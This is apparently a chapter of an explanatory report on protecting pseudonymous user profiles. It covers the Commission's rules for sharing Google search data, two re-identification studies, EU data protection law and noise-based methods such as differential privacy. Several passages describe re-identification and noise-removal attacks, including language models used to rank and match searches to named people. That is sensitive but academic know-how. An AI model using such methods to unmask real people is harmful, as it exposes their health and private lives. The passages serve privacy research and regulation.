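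The last step prevents a repeat of the AOL case, in which a single number linked three months of a user's searches. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Contracts also require recipients to keep the data apart from their other records, use it only to improve their search services, and not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors must check each recipient before it receives any data and at least once a year afterwards.

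### Why the Commission kept rare searches

The Commission rejected k-anonymity for whole searches because it would remove the rare ones that competitors need. It also argued that the words of a search are not a quasi-identifier, because an attacker is unlikely to know exactly what someone typed. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) quotes this reasoning. It also quotes an estimate that an attacker who assumed a searched name was the searcher's own would be wrong more than 99% of the time, because people mostly search for other names.

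An attacker can do better than that estimate suggests by choosing which searches to look at. Suppose 1% of a million searches containing names are by people looking for themselves. If a filter keeps half of those 10,000 searches and only 1 in 1,000 of the others, it leaves 5,000 searches by the named person and 990 by someone else. An attacker who assumed that each remaining search was by the person it named would be right more than 80% of the time.

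The Commission accepted that some risk would remain after the technical steps. It considered the risk too high if an attacker could reliably find a chosen person's searches, identify the author of a randomly chosen search, or identify large numbers of people by simple methods. It relied on the contracts to make any lower risk "insignificant". It also tested whether software could reassemble one person's scattered searches. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in groups of 1,000 searches, accuracy was as low as 10% for moderately similar searches and close to random guessing for dissimilar ones.

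Alphabet disagreed. It had tested an earlier draft of the rules on a week of Irish searches, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts working for at least two months, and reported identifying several people in under two hours. The Commission replied that these cases were not "at scale", but it tightened several rules, raising the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. In its July press release, the Commission stated that the decision "ensures anonymisation of search data".

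### Two tests of the filtered data

Two teams published tests of the new rules in November 2026. Sánchez and colleagues, from a university in Catalonia, examined searches made in Ireland and Spain between March and August. Alphabet gave them the data and the technical resources and paid their expenses. They first counted how many of the 4.87 billion Irish searches were unique:

| Details compared | Unique searches in one day's data | Unique searches in six months' data |
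|---|---|---|
| Words of the search | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| Words, location, device type and language | 43.8% | 24.3% |
| All of these and the date | 43.8% | 43.8% |

The words of a search become less distinctive over time because other people eventually type the same thing. If the date is attached, a search that was unique on Monday stays unique however much data Alphabet adds. But most unique searches contain nothing that points to a person, so the researchers looked for some that did.

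The researchers found that the filter checks each part of a search separately. A full name can pass if its parts are common words, as they would be if Mara's surname were Baker. The software that detects names, addresses and phone numbers also missed many that people had written in unusual ways. The researchers collected 421,314 Spanish searches in which people seemed to be writing about themselves, and a language model ranked them by how rare the names were. The team used public sources to trace about a dozen of the top 100 to named people. Some of the searches revealed health or relationship problems. In a narrower selection, the team identified five people from 15 searches. All the experiments of this kind cost less than $50.

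The team also linked separate searches by the same person. For example, about 50 searches in a language rare in Ireland were all made on one day in March, so they probably came from one traveller. The researchers could not name the traveller but could build a fairly detailed profile. They concluded that the rules fail all three of the EU privacy regulators' tests for anonymous data, since the researchers could use the data to isolate records, link them and infer facts about people.

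The second team, d'Entremont and colleagues, came from a Canadian privacy company, a hospital research institute in Ontario and a university in Brussels. Alphabet funded their study and supplied the data, but had no part in designing it or in the attempts to identify people. The researchers started from people instead of searches. They listed 98,501 named individuals in six countries, many of them speakers or athletes at public events, and collected public information about them. They then used a language model to look for searches that fitted this information. For instance, if Mara spoke at a conference in Lyon, a search made there that week for her home town library's opening hours might be hers.

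The team proposed matches for 1,972 people, and Google staff compared them with the names on the accounts. At least one search was correctly matched for 93 people, the match was wrong for 1,118, and the other 761 cases stayed unclear, often because the searcher had not been signed in. The team had verifiably identified 93 of 98,501 people, or 0.094%. The work took 283 hours, about three hours and €105 per correct match, which the researchers thought too little to deter an attacker. They still called the risk of identification insignificant.

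### Why the two verdicts differ

Sánchez and colleagues looked for names and addresses that the filter had missed. d'Entremont and colleagues deliberately left these out of their 0.094% figure, because they assumed that any detection software misses some. They calculated that the software would have to catch at least 88% of such identifiers to keep the risk within their limit, but they did not know what share Google's software catches.

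Sánchez and colleagues showed that the data contains identifiable people, but not how many. Their 12 in 100 came from the top of a ranked list, so the result doesn't show that 12% of searches or searchers are identifiable. They also had no access to account names. A rare name that fits the region and has only one match online is strong evidence of who the searcher is, but someone else may have typed it.

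The 0.094% rate is also limited to attempts by strangers to find people with public biographies. Most people are harder to research, so their risk from strangers may be lower. But the ethics board did not allow the team to target friends and relatives, and a former partner who knows Mara's address, habits and worries would start with much more information. If the rate did apply to 450 million people, it would amount to about 420,000 of them.

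Whether a rate like that is insignificant depends on the limit. d'Entremont and colleagues began with a 5% chance of identification, the strictest limit they found in existing standards for data that an organisation does not publish. They assumed a 30% chance that a recipient would try to identify people despite its contract, and a 12.6% chance of a data breach. If *V* is the share of people whom an attacker could identify, the overall risk is

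1 − (1 − 0.3V) × (1 − 0.126V)

This reaches 5% when *V* is about 11.9%. The researchers lowered the 11.9% to about 2.4% to allow for errors in the data and for matches that nobody can confirm. They then assumed that five separate teams would attack, which lowered the limit for each team to 0.47%. The rate they measured was a fifth of that limit.

If all 761 unclear cases were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, well above the limit. But only 93 of the 1,211 settled cases were correct, and if the same share of the unclear ones were, the rate would be about 0.15%. The assumption about contracts matters more. The researchers acknowledge that without the contracts, their method would allow a large number of people to be identified only if one accepted the 5% standard for the data alone.

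Sánchez and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that a low average risk is not enough, because the law requires anonymous data and even 0.1% of Europeans is hundreds of thousands of people. They also argue that a contract cannot stop a dishonest employee or a leak. d'Entremont and colleagues concede part of this, since an average can hide people at much higher risk. Their own rate for the area around Mechelen in Belgium was 0.67%, above the limit.

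The two teams and the Commission also disagree about whom the rules should protect. The Commission thinks Google must anonymise the people who search, not the people they search for. In its example, when a fan searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the data to protect are the fan's. If Mara searched for her brother's name and "multiple sclerosis", the rules would aim to hide Mara but not necessarily her brother. Sánchez and colleagues count exposing someone like her brother as a failure, and in one example they identified a searcher's boyfriend but not the searcher. d'Entremont and colleagues measured only the risk to searchers, but warned that the data will contain personal information about other people. The Commission agrees, and says that the EU's general privacy law therefore still applies to whoever receives the data.

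Alphabet paid for both studies and has a commercial interest in showing that sharing is dangerous. PPC Land reports that Alphabet contacted more than 60 outside parties during the Commission's consultation and paid several respondents for taking part. The low identification rate runs against that interest, which makes it more credible. But it depends on Google's own checks, which no outsider can repeat because only Google knows whose account each search came from. The European Commission has said that it can reopen the decision if independent tests change the facts it relied on.

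## Does data protection law still cover a pseudonymous profile?

European law still covers most pseudonymous profiles, at least when a service uses the profile to recognise someone and treat them differently from other people. In 2003 Kobsa and Schreck expected that an operator with only pseudonymous user models would fall outside privacy laws, because those laws protect identifiable people. That would have given companies a good reason to adopt Kobsa and Schreck's design, because they could have personalised their services without answering users' requests to see their data.

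The online advertising industry made a similar argument when its trade body, IAB Europe, assured the public that advertising data "does not identify you – the user – in the real world". The legal scholar Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016), in *Singling out people without knowing their names*, replied that a company can affect someone without knowing their name. An advertising network stores a code in each visitor's browser and reads it again on thousands of websites. The code lets the network pick one person out of millions, record what she reads and decide what to show her. A name would be less practical for this. Names are also easy to add later, because advertising companies match their codes with one another's. Researchers found that Google's DoubleClick network did this with more than 125 other companies, any of which might have known who a visitor was.

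If companies have the same duties whether or not a profile includes a name, they have less reason to remove names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers pseudonymised data but makes some duties easier to meet.

### Three definitions in the GDPR

- **Personal data** means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone can be identifiable indirectly, for example through a network address or a cookie's code. An explanatory passage in the GDPR counts "singling out" among the ways to identify a person.
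- **Pseudonymisation** means processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information. The holder must keep that information separate and protect it.
- **Profiling** means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, interests, behaviour or movements.

The advertiser was profiling when its software concluded that Mara "works at a desk". If the bookshop replaces her name with the code K7 and keeps the list of codes locked in another department, it has pseudonymised her record. The record is still personal data for the shop, because the shop can look up K7. The health site never had Mara's name to replace, because she signed up as "Heron", so whether Heron's record is personal data depends only on the first definition.

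### EDPS v SRB

In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered whether a coded record is personal data for a company that doesn't have the list of codes. The case began with the rescue of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) recounts that the SRB made an initial decision without consulting them, then invited their comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which it had hired to assess how the rescue had affected the shareholders and creditors.

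The SRB replaced the commenters' names with random codes, and only the SRB could link the codes back to people. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive anything. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back.

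The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed the authors' personal opinions. It disagreed with the Supervisor's view that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the list. Whether coded data are personal for a given holder depends on whether it has means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. A method doesn't count if its chance of success is insignificant in practice because the method is illegal, impossible, or takes disproportionate time, money and labour.

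This did not help the SRB. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), an organisation's duty to say who will receive data depends on its own position when it collects them. The SRB knew who the commenters were when it collected their comments, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte could never identify anyone. The case arose under the EU institutions' own privacy regulation, but that regulation's wording is so close to the GDPR's that lawyers expect courts to apply the ruling to companies as well.

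### Mara's data in different hands

Several cases like Mara's appear as examples in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. Applied to her records, they give these results:

| Holder | What it holds | Is it personal data for this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | Mara's name, address and purchases | Yes, because the shop knows who she is |
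| Agency that analyses sales for the shop | Her purchases under the code K7 | Yes, because it works on the shop's behalf, so the shop's ability to identify her counts |
| University that studies reading habits for its own purposes | The same coded purchases | Only if the university could realistically identify her |
| Advertiser | Pages she visited, under a code calculated from her browser's settings | Yes, because it uses the code to choose adverts for her |
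| Health site | Heron's searches and reading | Yes, by the same reasoning |

Data that were anonymous for the university five years ago may be personal data now. The relevant factors in the EDPB's draft include the cost and time needed to identify someone, the available technology and how unusual each record is. Mara's coded purchases include the obscure books she reviewed under her own name. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to identify forum users for a few dollars each, which makes it much harder to argue that tracing her would take disproportionate effort.

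The university also has to consider who might receive the file next. If the university is reasonably likely to pass it to a data broker that could identify Mara, the file is personal data for the broker and becomes personal data for the university too.

The advertiser's case is the most disputed. Deloitte could also tell one code from another, so a company might ask why its own codes should count as identifying people. The Board answers that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, as an advertiser does each time it picks an advert. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025*, some participants asked the regulators to reconsider the "singling out" test for advertising, and participants did not agree on whether singling someone out implies identifying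 them. *EDPS v SRB* did not concern advertising, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Regulators have meanwhile fined companies based on their own interpretation of the law. On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million). Xandr had run automatic auctions for advertising space in Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The authority found that Xandr had processed at least Norwegian users' phone advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they used the app. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, the authority ruled that these were personal data and also data about sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

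Xandr argued that it was only following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for consent. The authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. According to the decision, Xandr also deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Xandr can still appeal.

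By the same logic, an advertiser that learns visitor 58213 reads about multiple sclerosis probably holds health data, even with no name attached. It would not matter that Mara was reading for her brother, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Meta that the stricter rules apply whether or not the sensitive information is correct.

A fixed code also led to a fine in Italy. IQVIA, a health data company, had collected records on about a million patients from 800 family doctors and described the records as anonymous. Each patient kept one code throughout, as users do in a personalised system that works without names, and the Italian authority concluded that this made it possible to re-identify the patients. In September 2026 it fined IQVIA €7 million and gave it 120 days to rebuild the system or let the doctors anonymise the records themselves (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M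 over health data of 1M patients*).

### The regulators' guidelines

The Board published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *EDPB at a glance* (2025), they require an organisation to replace or delete identifiers and to store separately any information that could reverse the change. Doing this may make it easier for the organisation to justify using the data and to meet its security duties. The draft also treats data as personal if the organisation "or someone else" could link them back to an individual. This is broader than the Court's decision eight months later, and the Board has been revising the text since. Only the draft was available in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

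The separate draft on anonymisation, from July 2026, replaces an opinion from 2014. Data that meet three criteria are safely anonymous, and so outside the GDPR. The table applies the criteria to the news reader's record of "Spoke" and to a weekly count of people who read the health site's page on multiple sclerosis:

| Criterion | The data pass if | Spoke's record | Weekly count |
|---|---|---|---|
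| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Fails: probably nobody else has the same topics and reading times | Passes: it contains no individual records |
| No Linkage | Nobody can connect a record with another record about the same person elsewhere | Fails: Mara's public reviews cover the same interests | Passes |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a conclusion about one person that depends on that person's data | Fails: it reveals how closely she follows the hospital closure | Usually passes, unless someone can compare counts from just before and just after her visit |

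The last criterion needs a careful test, because people can draw conclusions about Mara from data that have nothing to do with her. Suppose the bookshop announces that most buyers of gardening memoirs are over 50, and a neighbour concludes that Mara is too. The EDPB suggests producing the published data with and without the person's record. If the neighbour could reach the same conclusion from both versions, the announcement is not personal data about Mara, although the neighbour's note that "Mara is over 50" is. If the neighbour could reach it only when her record is included, the data do not meet the criterion.

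Data that fail a criterion are not necessarily personal, but the organisation must then examine whether anyone could use the isolated records to single people out. It can do the whole assessment separately for each likely holder or, more simply and cautiously, ignore the differences between holders.

In its draft, the Board assumes that people generally obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. It does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. Such a contract may only supplement technical protection. This would weaken the argument for Google's search data, where both the European Commission and d'Entremont and colleagues relied heavily on contracts. The Board also warns against assuming that a holder has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people can identify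 others by accident. The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. It would also let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

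Supporters can say that the revised definition only writes down what the Court decided in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and the EDPS think it goes further. Their joint opinion objected that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also argued that the Commission should not decide the reach of the law by itself. Companies worry instead that a test based on each holder's abilities is expensive to apply and that its result can change without warning.

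The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition in their first draft in early 2026. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that a draft of 3 September brought part of the idea back in another form, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The profile held by Mara's advertiser could then fall outside the law if "identify" means finding out her name, but would remain covered if it means picking her out to show her an advert.

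The Council of the EU agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Earlier in the year, the Council had discussed a new article that would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's explanatory passages into its binding text. The European Data Protection Board would then have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other organisations from identifying people. The agreed position would also let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, although people could object.

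Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The privacy group noyb has counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has agreed its position, so the GDPR's current definitions still apply.

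### Rights over a profile

If a profile is personal data, the person it describes has rights over it. Access and correction are also in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The bookshop must normally answer Mara within a month:

| Right (GDPR article) | What Mara could ask | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (15) | For a copy of her data, including inferences, and to know where they came from and who received them | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
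| Correction (16) | To change a wrong entry or complete a misleading one | She may have to show that the entry is wrong |
| Erasure (17) | To delete her star ratings | The shop can keep records that the law requires, such as invoices |
| Portability (20) | For her ratings in a file that another shop's software can read | It covers data she supplied, including her behaviour on the site, but not the shop's inferences |
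| Objection (21) | To stop using her purchases for advertising | The shop must always stop for direct marketing, but can refuse in other cases if it has compelling reasons |
| Limits on automated decisions (22) | For a person to review a decision that software made alone | It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan, not book recommendations |

These rights are awkward to apply to inferences. Mara can demand to see "may change jobs soon" and its confidence of 0.55, but a prediction made with so little confidence is hard to prove wrong. She might do better to add a statement that she has no plans to leave, or to object to the profiling itself.

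The Omnibus could weaken some of these rights. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request if the person uses it for something other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data rights. The Commission also wanted to rewrite the limits on automated decisions, but the Council's first draft removed that change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

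California gives its residents similar rights against larger businesses. They can see, correct and delete their data and stop a business from selling it. The state defines personal information to include online identifiers and the inferences a business draws to build a profile. But a business has to delete only what it collected from the person, so a shop could keep data it bought elsewhere. The Delete Act of 2023 partly fills that gap. Since January 2026 Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start acting on the requests that August. People can include their phone's advertising ID, which helps a broker find a record with no name.

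### When the operator cannot tell whose profile it is

Suppose Mara e-mails the health site to ask for everything it holds on Heron, her pseudonym. The site can't tell whether the e-mail is really from her, so if it sends the file, it may be giving Heron's searches to her partner, an employer or a stranger who guessed the name. If it asks for her passport, it collects the information that the pseudonym was meant to keep from it.

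Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an operator that doesn't need to know who people are need not collect extra information to identify them just to comply with the law. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights of access, correction, erasure and portability do not apply, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The right to object and the limits on automated decisions still apply, as do general duties such as security. The 2025 draft on pseudonymisation applies the same rule to access and portability, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*. At the December 2025 meeting, some participants asked the Board to revisit its position on Article 11.

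A pseudonym that protects Mara well can therefore leave her without the right to inspect the profile behind it. If the coded file is anonymous to the university, the GDPR gives her no rights against the university at all. She would have to go to the bookshop, which can look up her code and should have told her that the university would receive the file.

An advertiser could abuse Article 11 of the GDPR by telling a woman that it cannot find her file, even though it recognises her browser every day. She could respond with the code from her browser or the advertising ID from her phone. That shows which record she means, but it is poor proof that the record is hers, because hundreds of companies may have received the same advertising ID and any of them could send the same request.

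A secret is better proof than an identifier. If Heron has a password, Mara can log in and download the file without giving her name. For a service without passwords, her phone can do the same job with a pair of digital keys:

1. When Mara becomes Heron, her phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the health site.
2. When she asks for her data, the site sends the phone a random number.
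3. The phone signs the number with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with Heron's public key and sends the file.

The site learns that the request came from whoever controls Heron's key, but not who that is. If identifying someone means distinguishing them from others, as the Board holds, this proof should satisfy Article 11. Using a new random number each time stops anyone from reusing an old reply. Mara can't use this method if she loses the phone and has no copy of the key, and if her partner can unlock the phone, he can get the whole file. With latent identification, the registrar could restore her access by confirming that she is Heron.

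## What does adding noise to a person's data protect, and what does it cost?

Adding noise to a person's profile protects them by making each entry doubtful. The noise still helps after someone has traced a pseudonym to its owner, because some of the entries may be false. It also makes personalisation less accurate, especially for people with unusual tastes.

### Adding a random number to each rating

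Huseyin Polat and Wenliang Du proposed in 2003 that customers disguise their ratings before a recommender receives them. In a simple version of their method, additive perturbation, Mara's phone picks a random number between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely, and adds it to her rating. She gave the gardening memoir 5 stars. If the phone picks −1.4, the bookshop receives 3.6, which could have come from a rating of 2, 3, 4 or 5.

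The shop can still work out what its customers think as a group, because positive and negative noise cancel out. The typical size of one such random number (its standard deviation) is 1.15. For an average over *n* raters, the typical error is 1.15 ÷ √n:

| People who rated the book | Typical error in its average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 stars |
| 20 | 0.26 stars |
| 1,000 | 0.04 stars |
| 10,000 | 0.012 stars |

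The error that noise adds to a book's average rating is too small to matter for a bestseller. But a history of canals with 20 ratings and a true average of 4.2 might appear as 3.9 or 4.5, which is enough to move it above or below many other books.

Collaborative filtering also has to compare people. In Polat and Du's scheme, each person's device first rescales the ratings by subtracting the person's average and dividing by the standard deviation, so Mara's 5, 3 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1. It then adds the noise. If *a* and *b* are two people's rescaled ratings of one book, and *r* and *s* are their noise, the shop multiplies

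(a + r) × (b + s) = ab + as + rb + rs

Only *ab* carries information about shared taste. The noise is independent of the ratings, so the other three terms average out to about zero over many books. With noise between −2 and 2 on the rescaled ratings, the typical error in the similarity of two people is about 0.07 if they have 1,000 books in common and 0.3 if they have 50. On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of 0.3 can make a good match look unrelated. Losing a match matters more to someone who reads about canals and old bicycles, who may have only three good ones, than to a thriller reader, who has thousands.

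The phone has to draw the noise once and reuse it, because if it sent the same rating every week with fresh noise, the shop could average 20 weeks and get within about 0.26 of the true rating. Noise with a fixed range also reveals some ratings at the ends of the scale. A five-star rating with noise above 1 comes out above 6, which no four-star rating can reach, so the shop can identify a quarter of all five-star ratings with certainty.

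### Replacing some of the ratings

Kobsa describes obfuscation as replacing a percentage of a person's ratings with other values. The person can then plausibly deny any leaked rating, since it may be one of the replacements.

Berkovsky, Kuflik and Ricci (2012), in *The impact of data obfuscation on the accuracy of collaborative filtering*, measured how replacing some of people's ratings affects predictions. They simulated a recommender with no central store, in which each person keeps their own profile. When Mara wants a prediction for a book, her device sends her ratings to other people's devices. Each device compares them with its owner's partly replaced ratings, then returns a similarity score and the owner's rating of the book. The protection is incomplete because Mara's ratings and each owner's rating of that book are sent unaltered.

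The researchers tested five ways of choosing the replacements on two sets of film ratings and one set of joke ratings, replacing up to 90% of each profile. The errors below are fractions of the rating scale's range, so an error of 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.28 stars.

| Replacement value | Rise in error at 90%, all users | Rise in error at 90%, users with many extreme ratings |
|---|---|---|
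| Always the highest, or always the lowest | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| The midpoint, a random value, or a random value that follows the overall spread of ratings | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.12 |

A rise of only 0.02 in average error, with nine ratings in ten replaced, can hide a large loss of personalisation, because most ratings lie near the middle of the scale. Even a program that ignored individuals and always predicted an item's average would miss by only 0.22 to 0.23. People want a recommender mainly for the books they will love or hate. When Berkovsky and colleagues looked at extreme ratings separately, predictions for them got clearly worse as the replacements increased, while predictions for moderate ratings hardly changed.

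The extreme ratings are also the ones people most want to hide. In a survey of 117 people, 22.6% agreed to make their extreme ratings public in return for better predictions, and 53.9% refused. Agreement rose to 27.8%, a statistically significant increase, when people were told that some of the ratings would be replaced.

### Recovering what the noise hid

Berkovsky and colleagues suggest that predictions survived because profiles are redundant. A small sample of ratings is enough to show that someone likes comedies, and the rest add little. That redundancy also helps an attacker. Suppose Mara gives five stars to 20 cycling guides and her phone adds noise between −2 and 2 to each rating. No single rating is reliable, but the average of all 20 is typically within 0.26 of 5, so the shop can still tell that she loves cycling guides.

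Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques*, turned this into a general method for removing noise:

1. Arrange the disguised data in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each item.
2. Look for patterns across columns, such as "people who score high on one cycling guide score high on the others", and measure how much of the variation each pattern accounts for.
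3. Calculate how much variation noise alone could produce in any pattern. For a table of 300 rows and 35 columns, and noise with a variance of 1, the theory gives a range from 0.43 to 1.80.
4. Keep the patterns above the upper limit, discard the rest, and rebuild the table from what remains.

An attacker can filter out much of the noise because real data concentrate in a few strong patterns, while random noise spreads thinly over all of them. The attacker needs to know how strong the noise is, but this is published as part of the perturbation method so that others can calculate with the data. Kargupta and colleagues used such filtering to recover close approximations of artificial data and a sound recording. Smooth waves are easier to recover than a table of ratings that is mostly gaps, but Zhang and colleagues showed in 2006 that similar filtering could recover much of the data disguised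 by Polat and Du's first scheme.

The first scheme also revealed which items a person had rated. Someone who sees that Mara rated a book about living with multiple sclerosis may not care how many stars she gave it. Polat and Du's later version therefore lets users add fake ratings, which are pure noise, for some of the items they have not rated. Okkalioglu, Koc and Polat (2016), in *Reconstructing rated items from perturbed data*, tried to separate the genuine ratings from the fakes for 943 users of a film site, who had rated about 6% of the films. They first used a noise filter, then a cruder method that ignored the disguised values and picked the films with the most votes on IMDb.

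| Share of unrated films given fake ratings | Genuine entries found by picking at random | Found by filtering noise | Found by IMDb popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| 3% | 68% | 83% | 85% |
| 6% | 52% | 75% | 78% |
| 12% | 35% | 65% | 69% |

The attack finds nearly twice as many genuine entries as random picking when there are many fakes, but it does little better than random when there are few, because most entries are then genuine. Stronger noise made no difference to the popularity method, which doesn't use the values. The method works because the scheme spreads its fakes evenly over all films, most of them obscure, while people mostly rate well-known ones. Mara's phone could choose popular books as fakes instead, but then her few obscure books, which are the ones that identify her, would stand out as genuine.

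### Differential privacy

Each of these schemes seemed safe until someone thought of a new attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a limit that holds against every attack, whatever the attacker already knows. It compares two versions of the data, *D* with Mara's records and *D′* without them. A randomised program *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible results,

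Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the results don't depend on Mara's data and are useless for learning about anyone. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with her data as without them. At ε = 1.1, the limit is about 3 times.

Suppose the health site publishes how many people read its page on multiple sclerosis each week. A neighbour who knows every other reader wants to find out whether Mara was one of them. The true count is 213 if she was and 212 if she wasn't, so the neighbour could tell from an exact figure. A differentially private site adds random noise to the count. The typical size of the noise is proportional to the most one person can change the count, here 1, divided by ε. At ε = 1.1 the typical error is about 1.3 readers, and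 a neighbour who initially thought it equally likely that Mara had or had not read the page can end up at most 75% sure.

The guarantee covers only what Mara's own records add, so people can still draw any conclusions about her that they could have drawn without them. It also depends on what counts as one person's data. A system that hides each rating individually may still reveal a great deal about someone who has given 500 ratings.

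### Telling the truth three times in four

The simplest differentially private method is randomised response, which the survey researcher Stanley Warner invented in 1965, long before differential privacy was defined. People toss a coin to decide whether to answer an embarrassing question truthfully. Suppose the health site asks Mara's phone whether she has read about multiple sclerosis. The phone simulates two coin tosses and gives the false answer if both come up heads, so its answer is true three times in four.

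A "yes" is three times as likely if the true answer is yes (0.75) as if it is no (0.25), so the limit e^ε is 3 and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

The site can still estimate how many of its users have read about the disease. If a share *p* of them have, the share who answer "yes" is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. If 3,000 of 10,000 phones answer "yes", then *p* is 10%, so about 1,000 people have read about it.

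The ε values of separate answers add up, so if the site asks fifty such questions, the total can reach 50 × 1.1, or about 55. The combined answers could then be up to 3⁵⁰ times as likely for one person as for another. That is a 24-digit number, so the guarantee gives practically no protection.

How much leaks depends on how the questions are related. Fifty unrelated facts each stay deniable. But if all fifty are signs of the same illness, they amount to asking one question fifty times, and the majority answer would be wrong in only about 1 case in 8,000. To keep the total privacy loss at 1.1, the phone would have to divide it among the questions. It could then tell the truth only 50.5% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin and ignoring the facts. A profile useful for personalisation has far more than fifty entries.

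### Who adds the noise

Mara's phone can add noise to her data before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. Or she can send accurate data to a server that she trusts to add noise to whatever it publishes. The second method is much more accurate because the server adds noise once, to the total, instead of to each phone's data. In the example with 10,000 phones, randomised response gives a count that is typically wrong by 87 people, while a trusted server with the same ε is typically wrong by 1.3.

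But the trusted server holds the real records, so an intruder, a court or the buyer in a bankruptcy sale gets them without any noise. Parra-Arnau, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies and Metrics in Personalized Information Systems*, sort protective methods by whom the user has to trust. Perturbing data on the user's side is one of the few methods that require no trust in anyone, but they note that it makes the service less useful.

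With local noise, where people add noise to their own data, the number of users a system needs in order to group similar items depends on how much each person has rated. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommender Systems* (2015) calculates this number and finds a gap between systems whose users have rated many items and systems whose users have rated few. Most shops have users who have rated few items.

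Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov tested the trusted-server approach on the Netflix ratings in 2009. Differential privacy seems to rule out personal recommendations, since Mara's list must change when her data do, so they split the work into two stages. First, the server learned which films go together and added noise to those statistics. It then combined them with one subscriber's own accurate ratings and showed the result only to that subscriber. The system gave formal privacy guarantees and still predicted ratings better than Cinematch, Netflix's own recommender at the time. However, the main guarantee covered single ratings, not a subscriber's entire history.

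Noise in the statistics would also weaken the attack by Calandrino and colleagues, because one sale would no longer visibly move a book on the list of related titles. It does not protect people's data from Netflix itself.

Results are worse when the noise goes into the data the recommender learns from. Müllner, Lex and colleagues tested this on several modern recommenders in 2024. Nearly everyone's recommendations changed, accuracy fell substantially, and the systems recommended popular items much more often. The shift was strongest for people who preferred unpopular items. This agrees with the arithmetic for the canal book, since it takes much less noise to hide a pattern that 20 people share than one that 10,000 share.

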